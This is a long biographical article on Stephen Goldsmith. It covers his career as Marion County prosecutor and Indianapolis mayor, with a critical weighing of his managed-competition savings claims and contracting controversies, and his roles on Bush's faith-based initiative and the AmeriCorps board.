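# Stephen Goldsmith: Prosecutor, Mayor of Indianapolis, New York Deputy Mayor and Harvard Professor

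## Who is Stephen Goldsmith, and how did he become mayor?

Stephen Goldsmith (born December 12, 1946) is an American Republican politician, lawyer and writer on city government. He grew up in Indianapolis, the capital of Indiana, served as the county's prosecutor for twelve years and then ran the city for eight. As mayor he drew national attention for managed competition, which means making a city's own employees and private companies bid against each other to provide a public service. He now teaches at Harvard, where he writes about how cities use data and artificial intelligence. His official biography, Data-Smart City Solutions' *Stephen Goldsmith*, lists most of his main posts:

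- 1979–1991: prosecutor of Marion County, which contains Indianapolis
- 1992–2000: mayor of Indianapolis (two terms)
- 2000: chief domestic policy adviser to George W. Bush's presidential campaign
- 2001–2010: chair of the Corporation for National and Community Service, the federal agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer program
- 2010–2011: deputy mayor of New York City for operations
- 2001 onward: Harvard Kennedy School, where he is now Derek Bok Professor of the Practice of Urban Policy
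- 2012 onward: founder and director of Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard program on data and technology in local government

He also lost two statewide races in Indiana, for lieutenant governor in 1988 and for governor in 1996.

### Education and early influences

Goldsmith graduated in 1968 from Wabash College, a small liberal arts college in Indiana, and then earned a law degree from the University of Michigan. He has credited different Wabash teachers at different times. In Wabash Magazine's *Leading from the Grassroots* (1998), while he was mayor, he praised the political science department but credited the economist Ben Rogge for his beliefs that smaller government is better, that free enterprise produces value best, and that regulation and taxes reduce opportunity in cities. In *A Lasting Influence*, he told Paige (2018) about Philip Wilder's constitutional law class, where he found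 that either the majority or the minority opinion could seem inevitably correct to someone who had read only that one. He also recalled George Lipsky, who taught him to follow threads of political philosophy over time.

An episode from college seems similar to his later work as mayor. His fraternity was losing money every month and did not want to raise its dues, so the members asked Goldsmith to find savings. He made 25 suggestions. He told Wabash Magazine that all of them improved the finances and each made somebody uncomfortable, for instance by adding a dime to the price of a Coke. He had expected gratitude, and perhaps the fraternity's presidency, but got neither.

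Goldsmith's political model was Richard Lugar, the Republican who became mayor of Indianapolis in 1968 and later a US senator. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *The 100th Episode Mailbag!*, a 2026 podcast episode in which Goldsmith was the guest instead of the host, he recalled Lugar as a Rhodes Scholar who occasionally communicated with him early in his career. "I wanted to be like him," he said. He thought being mayor was the hardest job in America and therefore a good one to have. There was no school for mayors, so he went to law school.

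Asked in the same episode what thread runs through his work, he answered that "there is always a better way to produce a high quality service." He applied this to prosecuting cases, restoring neighborhoods and making New York's bureaucracy more responsive. He also revised his earlier view of efficiency. In the old days, he said, it meant how much better an agency did something, but it should have meant how much more easily residents could get done what they needed. The thread is his own interpretation of his career, half a century on, and is broad enough to fit almost any reform. His years as prosecutor show more specifically what it meant in practice.

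### Twelve years as prosecutor

In 1978 Goldsmith ran for Marion County prosecutor and beat Judge Andrew Jacobs Sr., a Democrat. He was 31 and had no experience in criminal law, according to *Competitive Instinct*, a sympathetic 1993 profile in the libertarian magazine Reason. He took office in January 1979 and served three terms ("probably one term too many," he said in 2026). Reason credited him with prosecuting more people than anyone before him in Indianapolis and with a reputation for toughness on corruption. He still tells stories about the child support part of the job.

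Indiana's county prosecutors establish paternity and collect court-ordered child support under contract with the state, as the Monroe County Prosecutor's Office explains in *About/Contact Information*. Title IV-D of the federal Social Security Act requires every state to run a program for this work. The current Indiana Code lets the state use a private lawyer or firm instead only if it cannot reach a reasonable contract with the prosecutor and two-thirds of an advisory committee agree. The prosecutor's staff locate the absent parent and enforce the court's order, often by having the parent's employer withhold the money from wages.

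The government also benefits from child support collections. Parents on welfare assign their support rights to the state, according to the Boone County Prosecutor's Office. Under a federal rule in the 1980s, a family on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare program, kept the first $50 of support and lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar after that, according to the Institute for Research on Poverty at the University of Wisconsin. For the poorest families, much of any increase in collections would therefore have gone to reimburse the government.

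When Goldsmith arrived, the office was collecting $900,000 a year, Reason reported. He introduced bonuses and productivity raises for the staff, upgraded the computers and hired a private collection agency to find fathers who were hard to trace. After 12 years, collections had reached $36 million a year. On the Data-Smart City Solutions podcast, Goldsmith gave the same starting figure but put the final one at $38 million, and said he had done it "without hiring anybody."

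If the figures are right, collections rose fortyfold, or about 36 percent a year compounded. Inflation explains little of the increase, since US consumer prices rose only about 80 percent over the period. But one of the two accounts is Goldsmith's own, the other is an admiring profile that gives no source for its numbers, and neither cites an audit or a state report. Neither compares Marion County with other counties, which matters because federal rules were tightening nationwide. According to the Institute for Research on Poverty, Congress in the 1980s made states adopt guidelines for the size of awards and extended the time for establishing paternity to a child's eighteenth birthday. Collections would probably have risen under any competent prosecutor, though these changes alone would hardly have produced a fortyfold increase. The claim about hiring also needs qualifying, because a private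 agency's employees still have to be paid even though they are not on the county's payroll.

As collections rose, mothers telephoned in large numbers to ask when their court date was or whether a check was in the mail, and the office had nobody to answer. A vendor offered an automated line on which callers would key in a Social Security or case number and hear the answer. As Goldsmith tells it, everyone objected that the system would fail and that, even if it worked, poor parents would not know how to use it. The line took 6,000 calls on its first day. He dates this to "1978 or something", but he took office in 1979 and the calls came after collections rose, so the 1980s are more likely. He concluded that officials had been willing to leave callers with a bad service because they underestimated them.

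Before he became mayor, Goldsmith had already tied pay to results, hired a private contractor for part of the job, and used technology in place of extra staff, as he often did later.

His first try for higher office failed. In 1988 Lieutenant Governor John Mutz ran for governor and chose Goldsmith as his running mate. They lost to the Democrats Evan Bayh and Frank O'Bannon by 46.8 percent to 53.2 percent. (O'Bannon would beat Goldsmith again in 1996, that time for governor.)

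Goldsmith also held a criminal justice fellowship at Harvard's Kennedy School before he became mayor. His office was next door to George Kelling's, an expert on community policing, in which officers work with neighborhood residents to prevent trouble instead of mostly answering calls. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, wrote in a critical 1998 profile that Goldsmith came away a "true believer". Kelling and the political scientist James Q. Wilson had devised the "broken windows" strategy, in which police crack down on minor offenses such as public drunkenness in the hope of preventing worse ones.

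### Unigov: who elects the mayor, and what the mayor runs

Lugar largely created the office Goldsmith wanted, through Unigov. Short for "unified government", Unigov merged Indianapolis with most of Marion County's government and took effect in 1970. Before then, only residents of the old city elected the mayor, and many local services were run by nine townships or by 16 separate public corporations that the mayor barely controlled.

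A small group of Republicans planned the change during 1968, mostly in one member's home. Beurt SerVaas, president of the county council, convened the group, which included Lugar and John Mutz. According to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis, a lawyer they hired advised that the state legislature could merge the governments without asking local voters. That November, Republicans won the governorship and both houses of the legislature, in addition to the city offices they already held. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 16 and the House 66 to 29, and the governor signed it in March 1969.

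Supporters refused to hold a referendum because, as one Republican legislator admitted, "at the present time it would be defeated." The Indianapolis Recorder reported that Ned Lamkin, who helped write the law, held the same view decades later. Democrats called the plan "Unigrab". Many Black residents objected that adding some 250,000 mostly white suburbanites would dilute their vote.

The merger immediately changed the electorate. According to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Structure of Unigov*, the city grew from 82 to 402 square miles and from about 293,000 registered voters to 406,000. Four municipalities (Beech Grove, Lawrence, Southport and Speedway) stayed out and kept their own governments, but their residents also vote for the mayor of Indianapolis because they pay county taxes and receive county services. Democrats had won ten of the fourteen mayoral elections before the merger,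 but Republicans won all five held under Unigov before 1991.

The mayor's powers also grew, but less than the electorate did. The planners wanted eight departments under the mayor, but political opposition reduced the number to six: administration, metropolitan development, parks, public safety, public works and transportation. The mayor appointed their heads, subject to confirmation by a 29-member City-County Council. He could veto the council's acts and strike individual lines from the city budget, but the council could override him with a two-thirds vote. Much of local government was outside his control, as this summary shows.

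| Function | Who ran it in 1991 |
|---|---|
| Public schools | Eleven separate districts |
| Poor relief | Nine township trustees |
| Prosecution, jail and county records | Separately elected county officials |
| Policing | City police in and around the old city; the sheriff or suburban forces elsewhere |
| Airport, buses, libraries, public hospital | Separate corporations, over which mayor and council had indirect control through board appointments and budget review |

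Taxes also vary by area, because special districts inside the consolidated city each provide a service and charge the residents they serve. A suburban homeowner could therefore vote for mayor even though the mayor's police did not patrol their street and the mayor's government did not run their local school.

The American Prospect called the result a "numbers game". It said the suburbs joined the city politically but barely did so financially, apart from a small countywide tax for downtown. It also said that in the late 1990s Center Township, the poor core, paid a poor-relief tax ten times higher than any other area. The magazine somewhat overstates the financial separation, since transportation also had a countywide taxing district. Its point about statistics is harder to dispute. A family that left the old city for a suburb inside the county still counted as living in Indianapolis, so citywide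 figures on crime, schools or jobs combine prosperous suburbs with a struggling center. Anyone using those figures to judge a mayor needs to separate the two areas first.

Defenders credit the merger with a wider tax base, a strong credit rating and the revival of downtown. Drexel University's *Unigov at 50 Years* summarizes a fiftieth-anniversary discussion in which participants agreed with much of this but faulted the merger for leaving the city's schools segregated and short of money. One panelist said its real effect was to let outlying areas "grab a hold of Indianapolis."

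### The 1991 election

William Hudnut, the Republican who had succeeded Lugar as mayor, announced in December 1990 that he would not seek a fifth term. He had just lost a race for Indiana secretary of state, and a Democrat, Jeff Modisett, had won the prosecutor's office that Goldsmith was leaving. These losses made the Republican hold on the county look weaker than it had in years. Goldsmith, endorsed by the county party, beat state senator Virginia Blankenbaker in the May primary. The Democrats nominated Louis Mahern, a state senator for 15 years.

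The two nominees spent a record $2 million on advertising in one of the city's most negative mayoral campaigns, according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Municipal Election of 1991*. They argued about schools, which the mayor did not run, and Goldsmith said he would try to end court-ordered busing. Both supported community policing. They disagreed more sharply about money. The local Chamber of Commerce had estimated that repairing the city's infrastructure would cost $1.1 billion. Mahern accepted the estimate and proposed new taxes on stormwater and commuters and a higher sewer tax. Goldsmith said that $100 million to $200 million could be cut from it, and offered only to support a debate on higher user fees.

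Both Goldsmith and Mahern favored privatization, handing public services or assets to private companies, and supported selling assets such as the airport and golf courses to raise money. Goldsmith was again cautious about public spending late in the campaign, when he hesitated over an incentive package to attract a United Airlines maintenance base and a promised 18,000 jobs. Mahern endorsed the package at once and attacked him for the delay. Goldsmith replied that he was protecting taxpayers. He also ran advertisements promising women more child support.

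On November 5, 1991, Goldsmith won with 56.65 percent of the vote to Mahern's 40.90 percent, with turnout below 50 percent. Goldsmith dominated the overwhelmingly white outlying precincts that Unigov had brought into the city. Mahern kept the Black vote but lost many Catholic Democrats over his support for abortion rights. Democrats gained four seats on the council, but Republicans kept an 18 to 11 majority.

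Many of the suburban Republicans who elected him seem to have expected him to govern as Hudnut had. "I voted for more of the same. Now I feel betrayed," a former campaign volunteer told Reason eighteen months into the term.

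## What did he change in Indianapolis, and did it work?

Goldsmith had pledged to privatize up to 25 percent of city government, excluding police and fire. Soon after taking office in January 1992, he instead began letting city workers bid against private companies to keep their own work. Several services became much cheaper. The city's overall savings are harder to establish, and some of the contracts he awarded without bidding went badly.

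He ruled out raising taxes because residents and businesses were already leaving for the suburbs. In a speech that Benton reported in *Fresh ideas put to work in Indianapolis*, he joked that on a clear day he could "actually see the dollar bills crossing the city line" from his office.

### From privatization to competition

Goldsmith started with what he called the "Yellow Pages test". He wrote in 1997 that if the phone book listed three companies that provided a service, the city probably should not be in that business.

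To find such services, he set up the Service, Efficiency, and Lower Taxes for Indianapolis Commission (SELTIC), with nine or ten local business leaders as members (accounts differ) and more than 100 volunteers. Mitch Daniels, a vice president of the drug company Eli Lilly and a former Reagan aide, chaired it. The commission had no formal authority, but Goldsmith consistently followed its advice, according to City Journal's admiring article *Innovator in the Heartland*. The commission began with small services that employed few people, such as microfilming and window washing, where it could succeed quickly and upset hardly anyone.

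Goldsmith changed his mind about privatization after taking bids for the city's sewer billing. A private water company that already sent monthly bills to the same households offered to do the work for 5 percent less than the city was spending. Goldsmith was unimpressed and invited other bidders. Faced with rivals, the company offered to do it for 70 percent less, saving more than $2 million a year. He concluded that competition mattered more than private ownership, because a private company without rivals also had little reason to offer a good price.

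Osborne and Plastrik (1997), who tell this story in *Introducing Consequences for Performance*, add that he also had a practical motive, since letting employees bid helped him avoid a long fight with their union, the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME). Their account of the competitions is the most detailed, but it is sympathetic. Osborne had co-written *Reinventing Government*, which Goldsmith told his managers to read.

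### Potholes, trash and trucks

In early 1992 the transportation director, Mitch Roob, put a small share of the city's street repairs out to bid and told the union that its members could compete. The union replied that it could not win if its bid had to cover the cost of so many managers. The department had 36 supervisors for 90 crew members, and many of them were active Republicans who had helped elect Goldsmith. Roob laid off half the supervisors without warning. The local Republican party was furious, but the union agreed to work on a bid.

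The workers then had to find out what filling a pothole cost. An ordinary budget lists salaries, fuel and materials for a whole department, so it can't be compared with a contractor's price for one job. They used activity-based costing, which assigns each expense to the task that uses it, then divides the total by the amount of work done to get the full cost of one unit of a service. Roob paid a consultant $20,000 to help. The full cost came to $407 for each ton of hot asphalt put into potholes.

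Crews had up to eight people, including a supervisor, and normally two trucks. The workers cut this to four people and one truck, with no supervisor. Their projected cost fell by more than 25 percent, to roughly $300 a ton. They bid $6,700 for the first contract, a ten-block section of the northeast side, while seven private companies bid between about $20,000 and $450,000.

That comparison probably makes the city workers look better than they were. The companies knew how to resurface entire streets but not how to fill potholes, which the city had always done itself. City units also paid no sales, property or income tax, and Goldsmith did not add an equivalent charge to their bids. The contest cost far more than the repairs because Roob also hired private inspectors, whose contract alone was worth more than the repair job. The fall in the city's own cost per ton is better evidence. Harding's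 opinion column *Who is the greatest champion in the history of Indianapolis?* gives slightly different figures but a similar drop, from $425 to $307.

In trash collection, the city put 10 of its 11 districts out to bid and let nobody compete for more than three. City crews bid on three districts and won them all. They had negotiated a "gainsharing" agreement that let them keep 10 percent of any savings beyond their bid, and in the first year they received an average of $1,750 each. The city expected to save $14.8 million over three years. However, Lah (2002) argued in *The Shadow of Managed Competition* that measurement errors may have exaggerated this success, and that the process did not follow a strict bidding system.

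The garage that maintained the city's vehicles also kept its work. Its employees negotiated a 25 percent share of savings and began outsourcing jobs that private shops did better. They sent out 15 percent of auto body work in 1994 and 37 percent in 1995. Moore (1999) reported in *Indianapolis Fleet Services Wins Bid for City Contract* that the city later renewed the garage's contract to manage 2,900 vehicles.

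By 1996 the city had held 64 competitions. Its own workers had won 16 outright and split 13 more with private companies. The city had 4,416 jobs when Goldsmith took over, and he had cut more than 1,025 of them. Outside police and fire, the workforce had shrunk by over 40 percent. Skip Stitt, a deputy mayor, guessed that about a fifth of the 1,025 cuts were layoffs, all of them among managers and other non-union staff. Steve Fantauzzo, who led AFSCME locally and had opposed Goldsmith's election, later said the city ended up with fewer middle managers and a larger union workforce.

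### The wastewater contract

The largest early competition was for running the city's two wastewater treatment plants, which had won awards and employed just over 300 people. Goldsmith first wanted to sell them, but financial consultants told him no one would buy unless sewer rates could rise, so he decided to bid out their management instead. His own consultants, Ernst & Young, forecast that this might save only 5 percent, and union leaders read the firm's report aloud at a council meeting.

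The plants' managers had just offered to cut the next year's budget by about 5 percent. Once they had to bid, they found another 10 percent. Two private finalists each offered to save about $50 million over five years, roughly 22 percent of projected operating and capital costs. Michael Stayton, the public works director, rejected the managers' bid and had the two companies compete against each other. The White River Environmental Partnership, which joined the local water company with a large French wastewater firm, won with savings of $65 million over five years. Osborne and Plastrik put this at 29.5 percent, which implies that the plants would otherwise have cost about $220 million.

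Nearly 200 workers moved to the new operator in February 1994, at the same pay or better and with better benefits. The city had required the winner to recognize their union. The other 126 lost their jobs at the plants. About half took vacant city jobs, and the company paid for training and placement for the rest. The city moved the last eight or nine people into a new customer service unit. Formal union grievances fell from 38 to 1 in the first year, and Fantauzzo said most of the workers who had moved would not want to come back.

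The operator exceeded its discharge permit limits once in its first year, compared with 14 times in the last two years of city management. But fish died in the White River in two incidents, and critics blamed the company. A county grand jury and a consultant hired by the city cleared the company and attributed the deaths to low water and raw sewage overflowing from flawed city sewers. The state's environmental agency still held that the wastewater operations had contributed. Local environmentalists disagreed with the agency, and a larger fish kill had occurred several years earlier, when the city ran the plants. On the evidence of that first year, service did not get worse, and the permit record suggests it improved.

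### How much did the city save?

Osborne and Plastrik's total comes from the first 64 competitions and some other contracts. Goldsmith gave a House committee a much higher total in *Testimony of Stephen Goldsmith* (2013). Harding and the Mackinac Center (1998), a free-market think tank in Michigan, give totals higher still. *The Service Secret*, a short account of the competitions, and City Limits, a New York magazine that examined Goldsmith's record in 2010, report figures in between.

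| Claimed savings | Who gives the figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over $120 million | Osborne and Plastrik | Projection over seven years, from contracts let by 1996 |
| $190 million | Goldsmith, as reported by City Limits | Result of cutting the workforce outside police and fire by 40 percent |
| Over $200 million | *The Service Secret* | Projection over seven years, including the airport |
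| Over $400 million | Goldsmith | Eighty managed competitions |
| $480 million | Harding | Eight years' spending, compared with the average increase of the previous 12 years |
| Over $550 million | Mackinac Center | Taxpayers' savings since 1991 |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot all be estimates of one total. For example, a British company took over management of the airport in 1995, and the airport authority said this could save more than $100 million. But landing fees pay for most of the airport, so the savings would go to airlines, not taxpayers.

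The $480 million figure depends on a hypothetical budget. US consumer prices rose a little over 5 percent a year in the 12 years before Goldsmith took office, but only about 2.5 percent a year while he was mayor. Osborne and Plastrik's numbers imply an operating budget of roughly $430 million. If a city starting with that budget had raised spending only in line with prices, both before and during the eight years, it would appear to have saved about $500 million. Slower inflation could therefore explain the whole $480 million, unless the calculation corrects for it.

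Goldsmith's supporters make the stronger claim that the budget shrank. *Indiana cities to compete for Goldsmith Prize, rewarding bold local innovation* (2025), an announcement by Aim, the state's association of municipalities, says the city spent less in 2000 than in 1992. Some spending had moved elsewhere, though, so the drop may overstate the city's restraint. Asked in 1996 what the city gained from using a private firm for construction in its parks, the parks director, Leon Younger, said he "wouldn't say there was a savings". The point, he said, was to move the work from the operating budget to the capital budget.

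Jack Miller, president of the Indiana Alliance for Democracy and a contributor to Kennedy and Ritchie's 2001 anthology *To Market, To Market*, disputed the savings claims as a whole. According to City Limits' summary of his research, no one independently audited the savings, and nearly $300 million in extra spending on private services offset them. If the $190 million was only what the city saved on its own workforce, subtracting the contractors' bills leaves a loss of about $110 million, but if it was already net of those bills, Miller's subtraction counts them twice. Without an audit that could settle this, the individual contracts are the best evidence, and they support savings in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at most.

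### Pools, golf courses and donors

City Limits collected complaints from local activists and union officials. Goldsmith contracted out three public swimming pools, and fees rose, more than quadrupling at one popular pool. Attendance fell by 30 percent. The city took the pools back after three years.

The golf courses had been earning the city $3 million a year. Goldsmith gave the golf professionals who already ran them a no-bid contract, on the grounds that they could raise more revenue. According to Miller, revenue rose, but the professionals kept nearly all of it while the city still paid for capital improvements. The Indianapolis Star published a long exposé under the name "golfgate".

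An even larger no-bid contract gave Oscar Robertson Smoot, a new consortium led by the former basketball star Oscar Robertson, control of a $530 million program to build and repair infrastructure. The firm later gave $42,000 to Goldsmith's campaigns. City audits that Miller reviewed found shoddy work, overruns and delays, and in one case the firm laid sidewalks before the sewer lines beneath them. A displaced city engineer, George Tomonovich, sued over alleged overpayment and negligence. The administration dismissed him as disgruntled, then settled for $300,000 after local media confirmed his allegations, according to Kennedy (1999), in *Privatization and the Twenty-First Century City*.

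She also quotes a 1996 Star report that executives of the water company planned a fundraiser for Goldsmith 17 days after winning a city contract, and that bus and golf contractors had held similar events. This doesn't prove that companies won contracts because of donations. The county prosecutor investigated possible violations of bidding, wage and environmental laws, but no prosecutions followed, according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis.

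Neither Goldsmith nor his former aides answered City Limits' requests for interviews, but he had replied to some of the criticism earlier. When critics accused the managers of the wastewater plants of evading state bidding laws, he defended the managers and said the laws did not suit a twenty-first-century city. In 2013 he told Congress that for a century governments had fought corruption with procurement and civil service rules that limited public employees' freedom to decide how to act in particular cases. He argued that data now lets supervisors see what employees do, so governments can trust employees more. This is a weak defense of the golf contract, because his own best example, sewer billing, showed that a single unchallenged bidder offers a poor price.

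### Kennedy on participation and accountability

In 1999, Sheila Suess Kennedy, a law and policy professor at Indiana University in Indianapolis, made a political argument about contracting out, leaving aside whether it saved money. People take part in local government by sitting on boards, attending hearings, applying for permits and working for the city. When a city hands its functions to contractors, she argued, it needs fewer boards and holds fewer hearings, and residents lose the sense that the government is theirs.

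She argued more specifically that contracting out weakens accountability, the duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can question and judge them. Experienced middle managers can resist a mayor's bad ideas, but contractors who do so risk losing the contract. Companies that want city business also avoid criticizing the city, and reporters told her that sources were afraid to talk. Contractors also do not have to disclose all their financial records. Midway through his tenure, Goldsmith's administration unsuccessfully asked the state legislature to stop counting money already paid to a contractor as "public money", which would have put it beyond a public audit.

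Kennedy also reported that the number of Black employees outside the uniformed police and fire forces fell 33 percent between 1992 and 1998, from 690 to 460, while total city employment fell 27 percent. If both had fallen at the same rate, about 44 more Black employees would have kept city jobs. Stitt, however, said that city contracts with minority-owned firms had grown to $40 million by 1996, twenty times their 1991 level.

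Her evidence on participation is weaker than her evidence on accountability. It rests mostly on interviews and newspaper commentary, and she does not count hearings or volunteers before and after. The American Prospect reported that the number of community groups in Indianapolis doubled during Goldsmith's tenure, which counts against her view of participation.

### Neighborhoods and crime

Many of those groups were in neighborhoods where Goldsmith said he was spending the savings. In a recent column, *Cities must innovate to deliver services better, cheaper*, he puts the total investment in neighborhood infrastructure at $1.3 billion. He also created the Front Porch Alliance, a city office that formed partnerships with churches and community organizations. According to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis, which is mostly favorable to him, these partnerships had mixed success.

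Haughville, a poor neighborhood near downtown, was the most hopeful case. Soon after his election, Goldsmith offered to pay for repairs there if residents contributed labor. Olgen Williams, who ran a local social services agency, refused until the city showed it was serious. The two sides eventually worked together to attract four small manufacturers to an abandoned rail yard and open a health clinic, and homicides fell by half. But the federal government paid for the most expensive parts of the revival, with $30 million to replace a housing project with townhouses and $500,000 a year for community policing.

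Killings rose in the city as a whole. City police recorded 41 murders in their territory in 1989 and 121 in 1997, and the number of murders broke the annual record three times in four years. Crack cocaine had arrived in 1992, later than in the largest cities. Aim said in announcing a prize in Goldsmith's honor that overall crime was "dramatically reduced". Overall crime could have fallen while murders rose, since murders are a tiny share of crimes and the city police covered only part of Indianapolis, but Aim gives no figures.

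In a 1998 profile for The American Prospect, Michael Grunwald used Indianapolis to argue that mayors control rather little. Goldsmith refused to raise taxes, but residents' total tax bills rose because other local bodies, above all the school board, raised theirs. In his first week he told police captains to adopt community policing faster than any other city. Goldsmith recalled that they nodded, did nothing, and made it clear he could not force them. He told Grunwald that mayors could make some difference, but that what people expected of them was "just ludicrous".

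Grunwald's argument applies to Goldsmith's successes as well as his failures. If crack explains the murders, then the booming national economy explains much of the downtown revival, since Philadelphia, Cleveland and Detroit were reviving too. The argument is less persuasive on policing, because the mayor ran the city police. It applies least to the competitions, which Goldsmith chose and mostly controlled.

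McGovern and Goldsmith debated the mayor's housing record in the *Journal of Urban Affairs*. *Ideology, consciousness, and inner-city redevelopment* (McGovern, 2003) examined how Goldsmith's "populist ideology" affected the production of affordable housing in the most distressed neighborhoods. Goldsmith answered in the same issue with a rejoinder subtitled "Conservative Activism", which is listed in *The Indianapolis Experience*, a reading list from his program, Data-Smart City Solutions. McGovern then replied with reflections on government activism.

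Technology played a smaller part in these years than in his later work. In 1996 the city was negotiating for a private company to run its information systems, which was projected to save $37 million. By 1998 the city had a website, IndyGov.

### The elections of 1995 and 1996

AFSCME's members booed Goldsmith at their convention in 1991. In 1995 they gave him a standing ovation, though the union endorsed nobody because its teachers opposed the school board candidates he was promoting. That November he won a second term with 57.9 percent of the vote to Democrat Z. Mae Jimison's 35.7 percent. Only 26.5 percent of registered voters turned out, and he received about 46,000 fewer votes than in 1991.

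A year later he ran for governor and lost to Frank O'Bannon by 46.8 percent to 51.5 percent. During the campaign he faced allegations of influence peddling and charges that his spending cuts had left the city less able to treat its sewage. Goldsmith blamed the defeat partly on a backlash against privatization. He lost Marion County, whose voters had re-elected him as mayor by 22 points the year before, though turnout there is much higher in presidential years.

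## What did he do in Washington and New York?

In Washington, Goldsmith helped George W. Bush develop a national policy on religious charities based on a small Indianapolis program, then spent most of a decade leading the board of the agency that runs AmeriCorps. In New York, he supervised trash collection, building permits and much else for 14 months. He started many projects but left before most had measurable results, and a poor response to a blizzard hurt his reputation.

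### The 2000 campaign

Bush, then governor of Texas, gave the first major policy speech of his presidential campaign in Indianapolis in July 1999, while Goldsmith was still mayor. Bush called the Front Porch Alliance, the city's partnerships with churches and community groups, "the way things ought to be", according to Youth Today's *Indy Builds a Front Porch, Gov. Bush Likes the View* (2000). He said his administration would look first to groups like these wherever it saw a responsibility to help people.

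The plan would cost about $8 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Begins at Church, Gov. Bush Says* (1999). Of that, $6.3 billion would go to tax incentives, such as a charitable deduction for people who don't itemize, and $1.7 billion to grants for work such as mentoring prisoners' children. Bush also proposed a $200 million fund to expand or copy successful local programs.

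Politicians in both parties had already backed letting religious groups compete for public money. In 1996 Congress made it easier for states to hire religious groups to serve welfare recipients, under rules known as "charitable choice". In May 1999 Al Gore, Bush's eventual opponent, proposed extending those rules to programs on drug abuse, homelessness and teenage violence.

Indianapolis provided a very small working example. The alliance gave away about $120,000 a year, in grants of $500 to $5,000, and mostly helped groups find other money and get through city red tape. The Polis Center, a local research organization, evaluated it for two years. Participants found it helpful, but the program was too new and too broad for the center to measure any effect on crime, teenage pregnancy or school dropout rates. Bush's brother Jeb made an early attempt to copy it on a larger scale in Florida. His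 program covered six neighborhoods and made them file monthly and quarterly reports, the kind of paperwork Goldsmith had tried to spare small groups.

As chief domestic policy adviser, Goldsmith also spoke for Bush on taxes, health care and Social Security. In Salon's *Defining compassionate conservatism* (2000), he said Bush's philosophy rejected the extremes of big government and the Republican habit of treating government as the enemy. He said government should provide resources, for instance for poor older people's prescriptions, but in a way that respected markets and local organizations. The interviewer asked how this fit with a tax cut that gave 60 percent of the money to the richest tenth. Goldsmith replied that rates would fall more for low earners, but that people who pay little tax can't save much from a tax cut.

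### Public money for religious charities

On January 29, 2001, in his second week as president, Bush created a White House Office of Faith-Based and Community Initiatives and related centers in five federal departments. In *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders With Respect to Faith-Based and Community Initiatives* (Bush, 2001), he said he was entrusting the effort to John DiIulio, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who would run the office, and Goldsmith, who would continue to advise the president.

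Goldsmith had been Bush's first choice to run it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Minister of Ministries* (2001). The article originally said he lost the job after asking Vice President Dick Cheney for cabinet status. A correction six weeks later said he had not asked for cabinet status or met Cheney about the job, but gave no other reason why he lost it. Goldsmith became an unpaid adviser. He had also helped to recruit DiIulio, who ignored half a dozen calls from Bush's staff in 1999 and agreed to visit Austin only when Goldsmith phoned.

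The day after the announcement, Goldsmith explained the plan to reporters. "There is no pot of money set aside for faith-based organizations," he said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Mayor Steve Goldsmith, Reverend Mark Scott* (2001). Religious groups would bid for government contracts like everyone else. Public money could pay for a shelter's beds and food but not its Bibles, and anyone who needed help should have a secular alternative.

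Reporters pressed Goldsmith on where the religious part of a program began. Scott, a Boston minister, had just said he would use federal money to hire a teacher for a literature program for young men on probation, and that the reading might include the Bible. A reporter asked whether the government could pay for a Bible teacher. Goldsmith answered that the organization would have to pay for the teacher and the Bibles itself. He said a shelter with federal money could still hold prayers before lunch, as long as the government didn't force anyone to go there. His rule works for items budgeted separately, such as beds and Bibles, but is much harder to apply to Scott's program, where one teacher might teach literature and religion in the same lesson.

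Another reporter asked whether Scientologists and the Nation of Islam could apply. Goldsmith said any organization that met a contract's performance standards could compete, and that judging its beliefs instead would be "very dangerous grounds". He had made much the same argument for managed competition in Indianapolis.

The most specific objection was about hiring. On the day of the briefing, the Coalition Against Religious Discrimination (2001) sent Bush a letter from 19 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP, a Baptist committee and AFSCME, the union Goldsmith had dealt with in Indianapolis. Civil rights law lets religious institutions prefer members of their own faith when hiring, and the coalition argued that this exemption should not cover taxpayer-funded jobs. Goldsmith's safeguards did not address this objection because they protected the people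 receiving help, not job applicants.

Religious conservatives had different worries. The Southern Baptist Convention warned that government would end up regulating churches, and the broadcaster Pat Robertson foresaw public money helping Hare Krishnas recruit, according to the Orthodox Union's *A Faith-Based Rorschach Test* (2001). Goldsmith had already encountered the first concern in Indianapolis, where some of the most evangelical groups thanked him for his attitude but refused to take part because they feared government intrusion. He told reporters that their fear was "a reasonable concern".

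He was more popular than the policy. Rabbi David Saperstein of Reform Judaism's Religious Action Center called his appointment a "wise decision" but feared that having a prominent Jewish official attached to the program would give it "political cover", according to JTA's *Goldsmith Appointment Hailed, but Jews Wary of Charitable Choice* (2001).

Some people in Indianapolis had also complained of favoritism. Robert Burgbacher, who ran a long-established community center, told Youth Today that the city had passed over centers like his because, unlike the churches, they had not backed Goldsmith for mayor. A retired official of the local federation of centers thought instead that Goldsmith had cut their funding because he saw the federation as a monopoly.

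DiIulio himself called the case for religious programs "promising but not proven". In 2001 the House narrowly passed a bill to expand charitable choice, over objections the ACLU set out in *House Passes Bush Initiative for Government-Funded Religion*. The bill failed in Congress, and the administration then extended the charitable choice rules to most federal social programs without it. In 2002 Bush named Goldsmith to an advisory council on the initiative alongside five cabinet secretaries.

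### Chairing the AmeriCorps board

Bush also put Goldsmith on the board of the Corporation for National and Community Service, whose AmeriCorps program places people with charities for a period of service. He chaired the board from May 2001 until February 2009 and then became vice chair, according to the corporation's *Resolution 2009-02* (2009). He returned as interim chairman that October and left for New York in 2010. The board set policy and oversaw management, while a chief executive ran the agency day to day.

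The worst crisis of those years was over money. In 2003 a member who completed a year of service earned $4,725 toward education and had seven years to use it, so the agency had to keep enough in a trust fund to cover awards that members might not claim for years. It had not done so reliably. GAO's *Corporation for National and Community Service*, a review by Congress's investigators, found that enrollment had grown by about 20,000 between 1998 and 2001 and that no one had checked it against the number of awards the fund could support. The agency's data were unreliable, its top executives hardly communicated with one another, and it had to suspend enrollment.

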